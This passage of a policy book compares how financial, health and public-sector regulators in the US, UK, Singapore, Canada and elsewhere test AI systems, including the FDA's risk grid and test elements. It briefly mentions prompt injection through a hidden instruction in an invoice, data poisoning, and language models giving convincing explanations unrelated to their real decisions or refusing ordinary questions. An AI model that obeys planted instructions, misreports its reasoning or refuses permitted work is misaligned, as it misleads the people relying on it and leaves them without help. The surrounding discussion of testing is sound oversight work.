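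In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The committee wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, and wanted the Bank and the FCA to run stress tests of how firms would cope with a shock caused by AI. The FCA promised the guidance and delivered it ten weeks early. Guidance can't replace the stress tests, because it goes to each firm separately and the danger is that many firms will fail together.

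### Four threats in finance

The three countries also differ in how they deal with attacks, unfair lending, unexplained refusals and the failure of a shared supplier.

| Threat | United States | Singapore | UK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks on a firm's AI | SR 26-2 leaves out generative AI; general security duties and the voluntary Treasury framework remain | The draft named hidden instructions and poisoned data as risks | General duties on operational resilience |
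| Unfair lending | Anti-discrimination law, separate from model guidance | Fairness checks, in proportion to the risk | Equality law and the Consumer Duty |
| Unexplained refusals | Lenders must give specific reasons | Explainability, in proportion to the risk | Data protection law and the Consumer Duty |
| Failure of a shared supplier | SR 26-2 considers links between models, but within one bank | The draft covered concentration and contingency plans | FCA warning about overreliance; power to designate critical suppliers |

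Singapore's draft is the clearest on attacks. Techgoondu reported that it named prompt injection, as in the invoice with a hidden instruction, and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material that a model learns from or consults. A bank still has to test for these risks. None of this guidance would do much against a fraud like the one at Arup, because it concerns the AI that a firm uses, and the criminals used their own AI.

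American law is most specific about credit refusals. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its rules, a lender that turns someone down must give the main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The duty applies whatever software made the decision, so it still covers decisions made with generative AI, which SR 26-2 excludes.

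A bank that uses a language model can easily appear to meet this duty but will find it hard to meet honestly, because the model can write a convincing reason that had nothing to do with its decision. If the model refuses an applicant for "short employment history", a tester can rerun the file with ten years in the same job and everything else unchanged. If the model still refuses, the stated reason wasn't decisive, although it may have contributed. Across a few hundred refusals, the share that become approvals when retested would show roughly how far the bank can trust the explanations. An examiner could ask for that figure under existing law.

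Protection against unfair lending is less settled. The same Act forbids discrimination by race, sex and other characteristics, but in November 2025 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed that unequal outcomes alone no longer count as a breach. States can still bring their own cases, as Massachusetts did against Earnest.

Shared suppliers are a common weak point. The FCA warned of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*), and MAS included the same concern in its draft. Each bank can respond with a contingency plan, but the plans may all depend on the same alternative supplier, which a stress test could reveal. Supervisors would tell ten banks to assume that a widely used model is unavailable for three days, then ask each bank which services would stop and which supplier it would turn to. If eight named the same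 supplier, the supervisors could ask that supplier whether it could serve them all.

The UK Treasury can also designate a supplier as critical to the financial system, which lets regulators supervise the services it provides to firms. In January the committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers. When many banks depend on one model, using this power may do more good than giving the banks more instructions, because they can't make the supplier show them its records.

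### Whether finance needs rules for AI

Financial firms disagree about how much guidance they want from regulators. TheCityUK, which represents British financial and professional services, reported that some members wanted non-binding worked examples of how existing duties apply to AI. Others thought regulators should clarify the duties only where there was evidence of a well-defined problem. The EU has gone further than guidance and put some uses of AI in credit and insurance under its AI Act, which the chapter on certificates and independent testers covers.

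The best argument for existing duties is that they concern results. A refused applicant suffers the same harm whether the lender used a language model or a spreadsheet, and a law about refusals doesn't go out of date when a new model appears. A separate AI rule also needs a definition of AI, which gives firms a reason to argue about whether the systems they bought meet it. The American footnote creates this kind of boundary, since the validator's job now depends on whether a model counts as generative.

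A duty to produce good results doesn't tell a firm how to check whether it is producing them. Harm to a customer who never complains can go on for years before a supervisor invokes the duty, and by then the bank may have replaced the model and lost the records. It would help if supervisors used their existing powers to ask in advance for specific evidence, such as the number of independent test cases, the highest failure rate those cases can't rule out, and the results for each group of customers. Singapore's AI guidelines come closer to this than the American or British texts, but they too let the firm decide how much evidence is enough.

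## What health regulators ask for

Health regulators examine individual products, whereas bank supervisors mostly examine how a firm manages its models. For riskier products, health regulators expect evidence before the product goes on sale. Their powers are mostly limited to medical devices, so a product outside that definition may reach patients without any regulator seeing test results.

### When software counts as a medical device

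In US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A 2016 law excludes several kinds of software, including administrative tools and some decision support for health professionals. Decision support is excluded only if it doesn't analyse medical images or signals, and if the professional can independently review the basis of each recommendation. This exclusion doesn't cover software that advises patients.

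The FDA relaxed its guidance on decision support in January 2026. It no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a professional a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Those conditions still include independent review, which is hard to apply to language models. A doctor can look up a guideline that the model cites, but the model can also write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its recommendation, as with the loan refusals in the previous chapter.

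Many documentation tools probably fall outside the definition too, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that takes AI devices through FDA review. The hospital's discharge-note tool would probably not be subject to US device rules if it only drafted notes, but an added feature that recommended new doses could count as a device. A note that omits a changed dose can hurt a patient just as badly as a wrong recommendation, yet the hospital's own tests may be the only ones the drafting tool undergoes.

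### Whether the FDA has authorised any generative AI

The Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, found no authorised device that uses generative AI, and the trade publication MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market uses it "in a regulated way". However, Innolitics points to an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared on 23 December 2025 (K253281). UpDoc used the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

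The disagreement seems to be mainly about what counts as a language-model device. As Innolitics describes UpDoc's product, a language model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol runs underneath, and a clinician supervises. The FDA has therefore cleared at least one device that contains a language model, so the claim that it has cleared none is wrong or out of date. It does not appear to have authorised one in which the model makes the medical decisions. UpDoc's design, which resembles the bank experiment in which ordinary code applied the fixed rules, leaves much less for a regulator to test.

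### Changes agreed in advance

A device maker normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI products, which may change several times a year. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get certain changes approved in advance. In the plan, the maker describes the changes, explains how it will test each one, and assesses the risks. If a planned update passes the agreed tests, the maker can release it without another submission.

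The FDA accepted the first such plans in 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorised them, according to the law firm Covington's briefing *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The plans work best when the maker controls the change. They can't help if a supplier updates a rented foundation model without the maker noticing. Innolitics proposed in 2024 that makers rerun a fixed test every night to catch such updates. The test is cheap to run, but it only detects changes that affect the model's answers to the test questions.

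### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on 18 August 2026, is the agency's fullest account so far of how it might test such products. It proposes no change of policy and leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. Because it is neither draft nor final guidance, makers can't yet rely on it and reviewers can't hold them to it. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years, since the FDA's main guidance on AI devices came years after its 2019 discussion paper.

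The paper starts from a problem with ordinary device testing, which uses a representative sample of inputs and outputs. Generative AI may have too wide a range of possible inputs and outputs for this to be practical, according to a passage that RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, quotes in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. I think this is only partly right.

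The number of error-free test cases needed to support a claim doesn't depend on how many inputs are possible. The main difficulties are getting a sample that resembles future use and paying experts to mark it.

Makers would have to test the whole deployed configuration, not just the foundation model.

### The risk grid

The FDA would place each function of a product on a grid with two axes. The first axis is how independently the function acts. The least independent functions only give information, as a heart-risk score does. Functions at the next level direct the user towards an action, those at the third act under a clinician's supervision, and the most independent act alone. The second axis is how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be, from limited to severe. Riskier functions would need more evidence.

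The paper rates suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy as low-risk, and advising someone whether to go to hospital with chest pain as high-risk, even though that advice is only information. When the AI acts without supervision, the paper rates prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection as less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

Take a tool that helps people with type 2 diabetes adjust their long-acting insulin, which the paper also treats as high-risk. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar, so the consequences are severe. Its place on the other axis depends on how the maker designs it:

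| What the tool does | Activity | Who or what could stop a wrong dose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Charts the patient's morning readings | Non-directive information | The patient and clinician, who still choose the dose |
| Tells the patient to inject 14 units tonight | Action-directing information | The patient, if they notice |
| Enters a new dose that a nurse must approve | Supervised action | The nurse |
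| Changes the dose on an insulin pump | Autonomous action | Limits built into the pump |

The order of the middle two rows looks odd, because a tool whose doses patients inject themselves ranks as less independent than one whose doses a nurse must approve, yet the patient may be much less able to spot a mistake. The FDA may correct for this by rating functions for patients higher on the consequences axis. A maker could not lower that rating by adding "talk to your doctor". The FDA would also look at whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general facts about insulin can end with a specific dose.

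*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid with ISO 14971, an international standard for medical devices that combines the probability of harm with its severity. As a tool becomes more autonomous, people check it less and its errors are more likely to cause harm. But the experiments with doctors and caseworkers showed that a human check can be weak. Before a maker can count the nurse's check as a safeguard, it should have to plant wrong doses and measure how many the nurse catches.

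A maker can't yet tell from the grid what to submit. Covington notes that the FDA has not said how much evidence each region would need or how the regions relate to the three existing risk classes for devices.

### Ten things to test

The FDA calls the first stage of testing benchmarking, though it means more than a published set of questions. Makers would run large numbers of tests on the finished product without involving patients, choosing from ten elements according to the product's use and risk. The insulin tool might face tests like these:

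| Element | Possible test for the insulin tool |
| --- | --- |
| Recognising danger and escalating | A patient mentions sweating and confusion while asking about breakfast |
| Staying within scope | A user begs for a dose for their child |
| Calibration and deferral to clinicians | Readings from two meters contradict each other |
| Clinical knowledge | The patient has just started steroids, which raise blood sugar |
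| Gathering information | High readings follow several missed injections that the patient hasn't mentioned |
| Calculation | One reading is 10 mmol/L and the next is 180 mg/dL, which is the same level |
| Communication | The patient must be able to repeat the new dose correctly |
| Robustness | The same facts arrive in 20 different wordings |
| Performance across groups | Patients write in dialect or read poorly |
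| Conduct as an agent | The link to the glucose meter fails, leaving only yesterday's reading |

Excessive caution would also count as a failure, because a tool that refuses ordinary questions about insulin is useless and one that sends everyone to the emergency department causes harm. This would avoid a flaw in Trident-Bench, which rewarded every refusal.

The list covers most of the failures described in earlier chapters, including models that don't request missing facts. It has no pass marks. Makers would set their own acceptance criteria before testing, but Lenz objects that the paper doesn't explain how to derive them, and thinks it should have addressed this before discussing risk and methods. For the insulin tool, even a limit of one dangerous dose per 1,000 recommendations would allow 520 dangerous doses a year if 10,000 patients each got a recommendation every week.

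### Clinical confirmation

Benchmarking can't show how a product will perform with real patients and staff, so the FDA describes a second stage, called clinical confirmation. A maker could use any of five approaches, which become more rigorous and expose patients to more risk:

- a retrospective run on real patients' inputs, with some synthetic cases where real ones are scarce
- shadow deployment
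- conversations with trained actors who play patients
- clinicians' judgements of how the product handled real cases
- a prospective study, which follows patients from the start and may be randomised

Not every product would need a prospective study. The actors are the main addition to the steps in the previous chapters. They should be more realistic than the simulated patients in the Oxford trial, because medical schools have long trained people to play patients. However, an actor knows which symptoms are in the script, while a real patient may not realise that a missed injection matters.

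For the insulin tool, a retrospective study could compare its doses with those that specialists chose from the same records. It couldn't show whether patients would report their readings accurately or inject the dose displayed. Given the tool's place on the grid, the maker would probably need a prospective study. A study of 300 patients over 12 weeks would produce 3,600 weekly recommendations, but from only 300 independent patients. If none of them received a dangerous dose, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 patient in 100, by the rule of three.

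Many conversations have no single right answer, so the FDA suggests comparing the product with a panel's consensus or with a median clinician. The choice matters because about half of clinicians do better than the median one, so a product could match the median and still be worse than many patients' own doctors.

Showing that the product matches the median clinician would also take a large study. Suppose both make a dangerous error in 2% of cases, and the maker wants to rule out that the product is worse by more than one percentage point. For the usual 80% chance of success, the maker would need about 3,100 cases for the product and another 3,100 for the clinicians. The FDA asks for advice on sample sizes and acknowledges that some of these studies may be too small for traditional measures of effectiveness.

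### Who may mark the answers

Device makers would fix the scope, scoring criteria, graders and acceptance criteria before testing, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). The criteria would come from clinical guidelines or be approved by experts. The graders, whether people or AI models, would have to be independent of both the company selling the device and the developer of the foundation model.

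That condition is stricter than current practice. HealthBench uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as its judge, so under that condition its scores could not be used as evidence for a device built on an OpenAI model. Using a judge from another company would be better, but clinicians would still need to grade a random subsample.

Innolitics, which has lobbied for model judges since 2024, suggests having people annotate 1,000 of 10,000 reports and a model judge mark the rest. This reduces human annotation, but if 1% of the remaining reports contain a dangerous error and the judge is wrong 5% of the time, about five in six of its flags will be false alarms.

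The FDA may also let qualified third parties keep the test data, run part of the assessment or act as expert graders, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Innolitics likes the idea of a shared test because reviewers could compare products directly. The questions would have to stay secret, since the FDA lists leaks, saturation and unrepresentative cases as problems with public benchmarks.

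### Less certainty before release

The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Makers might repeat the benchmarks regularly, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for drift. Innolitics, whose clients would save money under such a policy, strongly favours it. It argues that a study before release tests one version of the product on one group of patients, and can bankrupt a small company.

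Lenz is more sceptical that it will happen. FDA guidance already allows data collected after release to settle some questions about effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this. The monitoring might also require new legal powers.

I would allow the trade for only part of the insulin tool's evidence. Monitoring is a reasonable way to learn how well the tool controls blood sugar over a year, because clinicians measure blood sugar anyway. But before any patient is at risk, the maker can use actors to test whether the tool recognises dangerously low blood sugar.

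### A confidential file on the foundation model

A company that builds the insulin tool on a rented model may not know how the model's developer trained it. The FDA therefore suggests a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File". The developer would give the agency confidential information about the model, which device makers could refer to in their applications with the developer's permission. Morrison Foerster's *4 Questions About the FDA's Approach to Generative AI* (2026) compares this with drugs, where the maker of a gel capsule can explain its ingredients to the FDA without revealing them to every company that uses the capsule.

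The file might cover the model's architecture, the origins of its training data, known failures in healthcare, results for different groups, and guardrails. It might also include a commitment to give notice of updates. I think this would be the most valuable item, because the device maker would then know when to test again. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its own product works.

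The file's main weakness is that it is voluntary. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Some may disclose to attract medical customers, but developers whose models have embarrassing failures in healthcare have the most reason not to. Hospitals also might not see the file.

### Licensing AI like a clinician

The FDA calls its approach competency-based and draws on academic proposals to regulate medical AI more like a doctor. The paper cites a licensing framework that Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel published in *JAMA* in 2026, along with related work by Patel and Blumenthal. Medicine combines exams with supervised practice, periodic reassessment and the power to withdraw a licence, because no exam covers every patient a doctor will meet. Testing an AI system with open-ended inputs presents a similar problem, so a similar combination might work. Utah's prescription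 pilot already resembles supervised practice, since doctors check fewer renewals as the system builds a record.

The main objection is that exams built for humans are designed around human patterns of error. A few hundred questions can reveal a lot about a doctor because people with one medical skill tend to have related ones. Someone who can manage a complicated case of diabetes can almost certainly convert units, and won't choose a different dose because the patient phrased the question differently. A language model might manage the same case but get the conversion wrong, or change the dose when the question is reworded. In the Oxford trial, models' good scores on licensing-exam questions poorly predicted how well people would do when using them.

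Doctors' mistakes are also more varied than those of a single AI model. If one doctor misunderstands a drug interaction, a colleague or pharmacist may know better. If a model gets the interaction wrong, thousands of copies will repeat the error in every clinic that uses them. But the developer can correct all the copies at once, which nobody can do with doctors.

The FDA's ten elements address part of the objection. They include repeated runs, reworded questions and hidden instructions, which are software tests that no medical school uses. These tests make the proposal considerably better than a licensing exam for machines. But doctors also spend years under supervision before working alone, and the paper has no fixed equivalent. If regulators keep the analogy, they should copy the supervised practice at least as carefully as the exam.

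### What the comments ask for

The FDA received more than 500 comments, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the advice varied widely. The commenters included patients, healthcare providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). They disagreed most about responsibility, new requirements and how much evidence should be needed before release.

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for the devices' safety and performance. They argue that a tool's makers are best placed to evaluate it. That is true of the model, but makers can't see whether nurses on a busy ward have stopped reading its output. ATA Action, a telehealth lobby group, also asked for clear accountability, according to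 the headline of a comment published by Targeted News Service.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, foundation-model developers and health systems, gives the business view in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It supports using the two axes to think about risk but doesn't want a product's position on them to decide its legal class or its route to market. It asks for objective criteria with worked examples, and warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design around the categories instead of the risks. The insulin table suggests that this concern is reasonable, since a small change in design can move a tool across a boundary without making it any safer.

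I find the Chamber less convincing on patients. It objects to treating tools for patients as riskier by default, and wants the FDA to consider what happens between the output and the clinical decision. A tool that prepares questions for a future appointment is much safer than one that changes a dose, but the Oxford trial showed how poorly people can judge a chatbot's suggestions. A higher risk rating seems a sensible default, and a maker could overturn it with a good experiment on its own users.

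The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency" because it implies a general, human-like ability. It would rather test each task the device is meant to perform and report where it fails. The ten elements would do much the same in practice, and a buyer would learn more from results for each task than from a general pass.

Device makers have mostly resisted new requirements. AdvaMed, their main US lobby group, argued that the FDA's existing powers were enough for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology thought the agency needed to update its procedures (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). The FDA also asked in 2025 how to measure AI devices' performance in real use. According to Healthcare Dive, patients called for stronger reporting after release, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, and device companies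 preferred the existing rules.

The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies, asked the FDA to keep rigorous review before release and strengthen surveillance afterwards, according to the headline of its comment on Targeted News Service. That would rule out much of the trade Innolitics wants. The American Medical Association's *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine* calls for oversight based on risk. Almost everyone in the debate accepts that phrase, but they disagree over how much evidence each level of risk requires.

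### The UK's safety standards

In England, two NHS clinical safety standards also apply to health IT systems, whether or not the product is a medical device. DCB0129 covers the manufacturer, and DCB0160 covers the organisation that deploys the system. Both organisations must appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log and write a safety case. For the discharge-note tool, the manufacturer might list "omits a changed dose" as a hazard and show how it reduced the risk. The hospital would then do the same for its own wards, records and staff.

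This partly settles the American argument about responsibility, because the maker is responsible for the product and the hospital for how it uses it. However, the standards were not written for language models, and they set no minimum number of test cases or maximum rate of omissions. Each organisation has to decide how much evidence is enough, as with Singapore's guidelines for banks.

The UK also differs on when an AI scribe counts as a medical device. In guidance from April 2025, NHS England says that a tool that only transcribes speech is probably not a medical device, but one that uses generative AI to summarise probably is. It expects summarising tools to have at least Class I status, the lowest class. Manufacturers in that class generally self-declare that they meet the requirements, so Class I status doesn't mean that an outsider has measured how often the summaries omit something.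 NHS England also tells NHS organisations to apply the clinical safety standards, which may do more to protect patients.

The rules may change again. In September 2025 the MHRA, which runs the AI Airlock, set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise it on a new framework. The commission's call for evidence covered whether current rules are adequate, how to keep products safe as they change, and how regulators, companies, healthcare organisations and clinicians should share responsibility.

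## What governments ask of their own AI

A government agency that uses AI usually answers to another part of the same government, which may also want the technology to save money, whereas banks and device makers answer to an outside regulator. Agencies also owe people more than companies owe their customers. Someone refused a benefit can generally expect reasons, a chance to appeal and the same treatment as others in the same position. A system that is right 99% of the time can still breach these duties if nobody can explain its errors or if most of them affect one group.

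### High-impact AI in the United States

The main US policy is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo known as M-25-21. It was issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management. The memo replaced a 2024 Biden-era version but kept much of the earlier version's approach to risk.

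The memo's strictest rules apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. It lists 15 purposes that agencies must presume to be high-impact when AI is a principal basis for a decision. They include diagnosing patients, deciding who qualifies for a benefit, detecting fraud against government services and screening job applicants. An official can override the presumption by explaining in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why a particular use doesn't meet the definition.

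The memo doesn't cover software that only follows rules written by people. Australia's Robodebt program, which averaged incomes with simple arithmetic, would therefore have been exempt.

Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for each high-impact use. For a benefits agency, they leave a lot to decide:

| Practice | What M-25-21 requires | What the agency still has to decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
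| Testing before use | Tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes, and a plan to reduce risks | How many cases to test, and how many errors are too many |
| Impact assessment | A signed document on purpose, data, costs, effects on rights and a reviewer's concerns | What benefit would justify the risk |
| Monitoring | Tests and periodic human review, where feasible | How often to check, and how large a sample to use |
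| Trained operators | Periodic training and assessment, specific to the system | Whether staff must show that they can catch planted errors |
| Human oversight | Oversight suited to the use, with a fail-safe where practicable | Whether officials read the file before they see the AI's suggestion |
| Appeal | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | Whether the refusal letter mentions AI |
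| User feedback | A way for users and the public to comment, where appropriate | How to reach people who never applied |

An agency that rents a model often can't inspect it. In that case, memo M-25-21 lets the agency query the system and study the answers, or send test data to the vendor and receive the results. Both methods can expose the test questions to the vendor. The memo separately advises agencies to check that vendors haven't trained on those questions.

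An independent reviewer must check the impact assessment, but the reviewer works for the same agency and only needs to have had no part in developing the system. Another official then signs to accept the risk.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document all seven practices for their high-impact uses. They had to stop using any AI that didn't comply. Pilots are exempt if they are small and short, the chief AI officer certifies them, and people can opt in or out where possible. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice if following it would increase risks overall or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and certify every year that the waiver is still valid.

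Contractors helped develop 72% of the deployed federal AI systems whose origins agencies disclosed, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). A companion memo on purchasing, M-25-22, calls for contract terms that let agencies keep monitoring a product's performance. Another memo, M-26-04 from December 2025, asks vendors of language models for documents such as a model card, which summarises what a model is for and how its developer tested it. A model card can help an agency choose a supplier, but it describes the foundation model, not the agency's finished chatbot. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, recommends that agencies collect and apply lessons from past purchases.

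### What the inventories show

Most agencies must publish a list of their AI uses every year. The 2025 lists contain about 3,600 uses, 12% of them high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Brookings counted 445 high-impact uses and found that the entries for more than 85% of those in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. However, agencies began publishing these lists in January, before the deadline, and some may have run tests without reporting them.

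The news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the April deadline and reported very uneven results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had completed the new fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use didn't yet meet all the requirements. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither replied nor posted an update.

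FedScoop found hardly any waivers. The Department of Energy had waived independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos, though it didn't class the tool as high-impact. An agency has little need for a waiver if it can remove the high-impact label, as the department did for two Microsoft Copilot tools at another laboratory. That may be reasonable if staff only use them to draft emails, but Department of Veterans Affairs staff used a similar tool to write clinical notes.

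Homeland Security updated its list in July, three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department had filled in most of the missing safeguards, but that some entries now contained less information. Customs and Border Protection, part of the department, downgraded an identity app for travellers without giving a reason and deleted what it had written about the app's safeguards. The immigration enforcement agency ICE moved a licence-plate tool back to the pilot stage, where the minimum practices don't apply, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025. A translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use for a year while the public list showed it as not yet deployed.

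Inspectors who looked beyond the lists found similar gaps. Managers at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) said that staff had checked the data behind their AI, but only one of the five cases that inspectors examined had documents describing the testing (Bracken, 2026, *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*). The IRS promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after the deadline. The agency has hundreds of AI uses and hasn't assessed the risks of some of them (Cohn, 2026, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*).

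Even if agencies completed all their paperwork perfectly, the public would learn little about how well these systems work, because M-25-21 doesn't require agencies to publish how many cases they tested or how many failed. An agency that tested its system on 20 easy questions and one that used 3,000 realistic ones could both truthfully report that they had tested before use.

### When AI is a "principal basis" for a decision

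Much of the disagreement about compliance is over the phrase "principal basis". If a program scores 1,000 benefit claims for fraud and officials investigate the 50 with the highest scores, those 50 people are under investigation only because of their scores. Wrongly flagged applicants in Amsterdam's welfare pilot faced the same problem. The agency could still argue that the score isn't a principal basis for anything, because officials decide each case.

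The Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small firms, had almost the same argument with its inspector general over a model it was piloting to detect fraud in pandemic relief loans. The agency had left the model off its public list. The inspector general considered the model high-impact, while managers said it wasn't, although it might flag loans as fraudulent, according to Bracken (2026), in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*. The inspector general seems to have the better case, since fraud detection is on the memo's list. The SBA later accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to identify high-impact uses better.

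Other agencies have also argued that their AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across agencies' 2024 and 2025 lists. Agencies had kept the stricter label on 175 of the riskier uses and removed it from 32, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. They gave this reason in more than half of the 32 cases. The lists also include 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not.

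In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for federal agencies, advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants generally isn't high-impact. OPM reasons that if an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work, that review justifies the decision. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026) reports that OPM thought agencies had been "overly cautious". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, objects that an AI summary or recommendation can strongly influence who gets a job without being subject to the minimum practices.

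OPM's argument works only if the review is independent, and experiments suggest that it often isn't. Caseworkers in the Los Angeles trial, for example, did much worse on easy questions after seeing a wrong suggestion. An agency that wants to rely on OPM's reasoning should first test whether its officials catch planted errors. Without such a test, the agency is exempting the tool on the assumption that their review is independent.

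Independent review also takes staff time. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff and budget cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). The official would let AI agents work without a person only if they had minimal access and the agency monitored them continuously. Those controls can limit the damage an agent does to a network, but they won't show whether it has misread a farmer's application.

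Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would cover many more systems, so the requirements would have to be lighter for the trivial ones. Canada's rules work roughly this way.

### Canada's four levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, binds most federal departments. It applies to technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement in administrative decisions, including software that follows fixed rules, so it would probably cover a scheme like Robodebt.

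Before a department launches a system, it completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Some questions add risk points, for example if the decision affects vulnerable people or is hard to reverse. Others give credit for precautions such as consulting experts or checking the quality of the data. The risk points, as a percentage of the maximum, place the system at one of four levels:

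| Level | Score | Peer review | Final decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | None | Software may decide alone |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | At least one qualified expert | Software may decide alone |
| III: high | 51–75% | At least one qualified expert | A person must decide |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | At least two qualified experts | A person must decide |

A department can instead meet the peer-review requirement by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. It must also publish the results of its assessment.

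Suppose a department wants software to decide whether unemployed people have looked hard enough for work. The software scores 55% on the risk questions, which is Level III, so a person would have to make each final decision. But if the department earns at least 80% of the available credit for precautions, the scheme reduces the risk score by 15%. The result is about 47%, which is Level II, so the software may refuse claims without a person making the final decision.

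The reduction sensibly rewards departments for taking precautions, and the fixed levels leave less room for argument than "principal basis" does. But the department answers the questions itself, and a few generous answers can remove the duty to have a person decide. The score is also based on the department's description of the system and its precautions, not on measured accuracy. The reduction would be easier to defend if a department had to show low error rates on real past claims to get it.

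### The UK, Australia and Ireland

The UK relies more on advice. Its *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), published on 8 September, is "a starting point" for public-sector teams. A team lists what could go wrong, scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, and multiplies the two scores. It then compares the result with the level of risk the department is willing to accept, ideally one its board has approved.

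The scores are less precise than they look, because the same harm can score differently depending on how a team interprets likelihood. Suppose a benefits chatbot gives a harmful answer in 4% of its 10,000 daily conversations, or 400 a day, and the team scores the impact as 4. If the team takes likelihood to mean the chance of harm in one conversation, likelihood scores 1, which covers anything below 5%, and the risk score is 1 × 4 = 4. If the team takes it to mean the chance that any such harm will occur, likelihood scores 5 and the risk score is 5 × 4 = 20.

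The toolkit also suggests BERTScore for analysing language models. BERTScore measures how similar a text is to a reference text, but the first chapter showed that this similarity is an unreliable guide to whether an answer is right.

The UK's transparency requirement is firmer. Since 2024, government policy has required central departments to publish a record of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with people directly. A record explains what the tool does, how officials use it and who is responsible. Both the toolkit and the records requirement are government policy, so a new government could change or drop either without a vote in Parliament. Departments would still be bound by equality and data protection law, which the toolkit lists among the laws teams should consider.

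Australia also separates duties from technical advice. A government-wide policy on responsible use of AI binds most federal agencies, and their managers answer for meeting it. A version that took effect in December 2025 introduced impact assessments for some uses. The Digital Transformation Agency's technical standard, published in July 2025, explains how to design, test, monitor and retire a system, and gives engineers more practical help than the policy does.

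Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE) describes its 2026 guidance, *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, as "advisory rather than mandatory". The guidance sets out seven principles as questions for agencies to ask, and includes a worked example of a public information chatbot. The centre advises agencies to define what counts as ready before testing begins, and to ask suppliers for verifiable evidence, such as independent assurance reports and a list of the software components in the product. Because the guidance deals with security, an agency could follow all of it and still deploy a chatbot that gives people the wrong rule about their pension. Irish agencies also have duties under the EU's AI Act, which the next chapter covers.

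### Whether agencies can grade themselves

In all these countries, the agency that wants to use a system also does most of the assessment. Staff who have spent a year on a tool complete its assessment, and in the US a colleague reviews it. Even an honest manager will tend to see a borderline use as low-impact when under pressure to clear a backlog.

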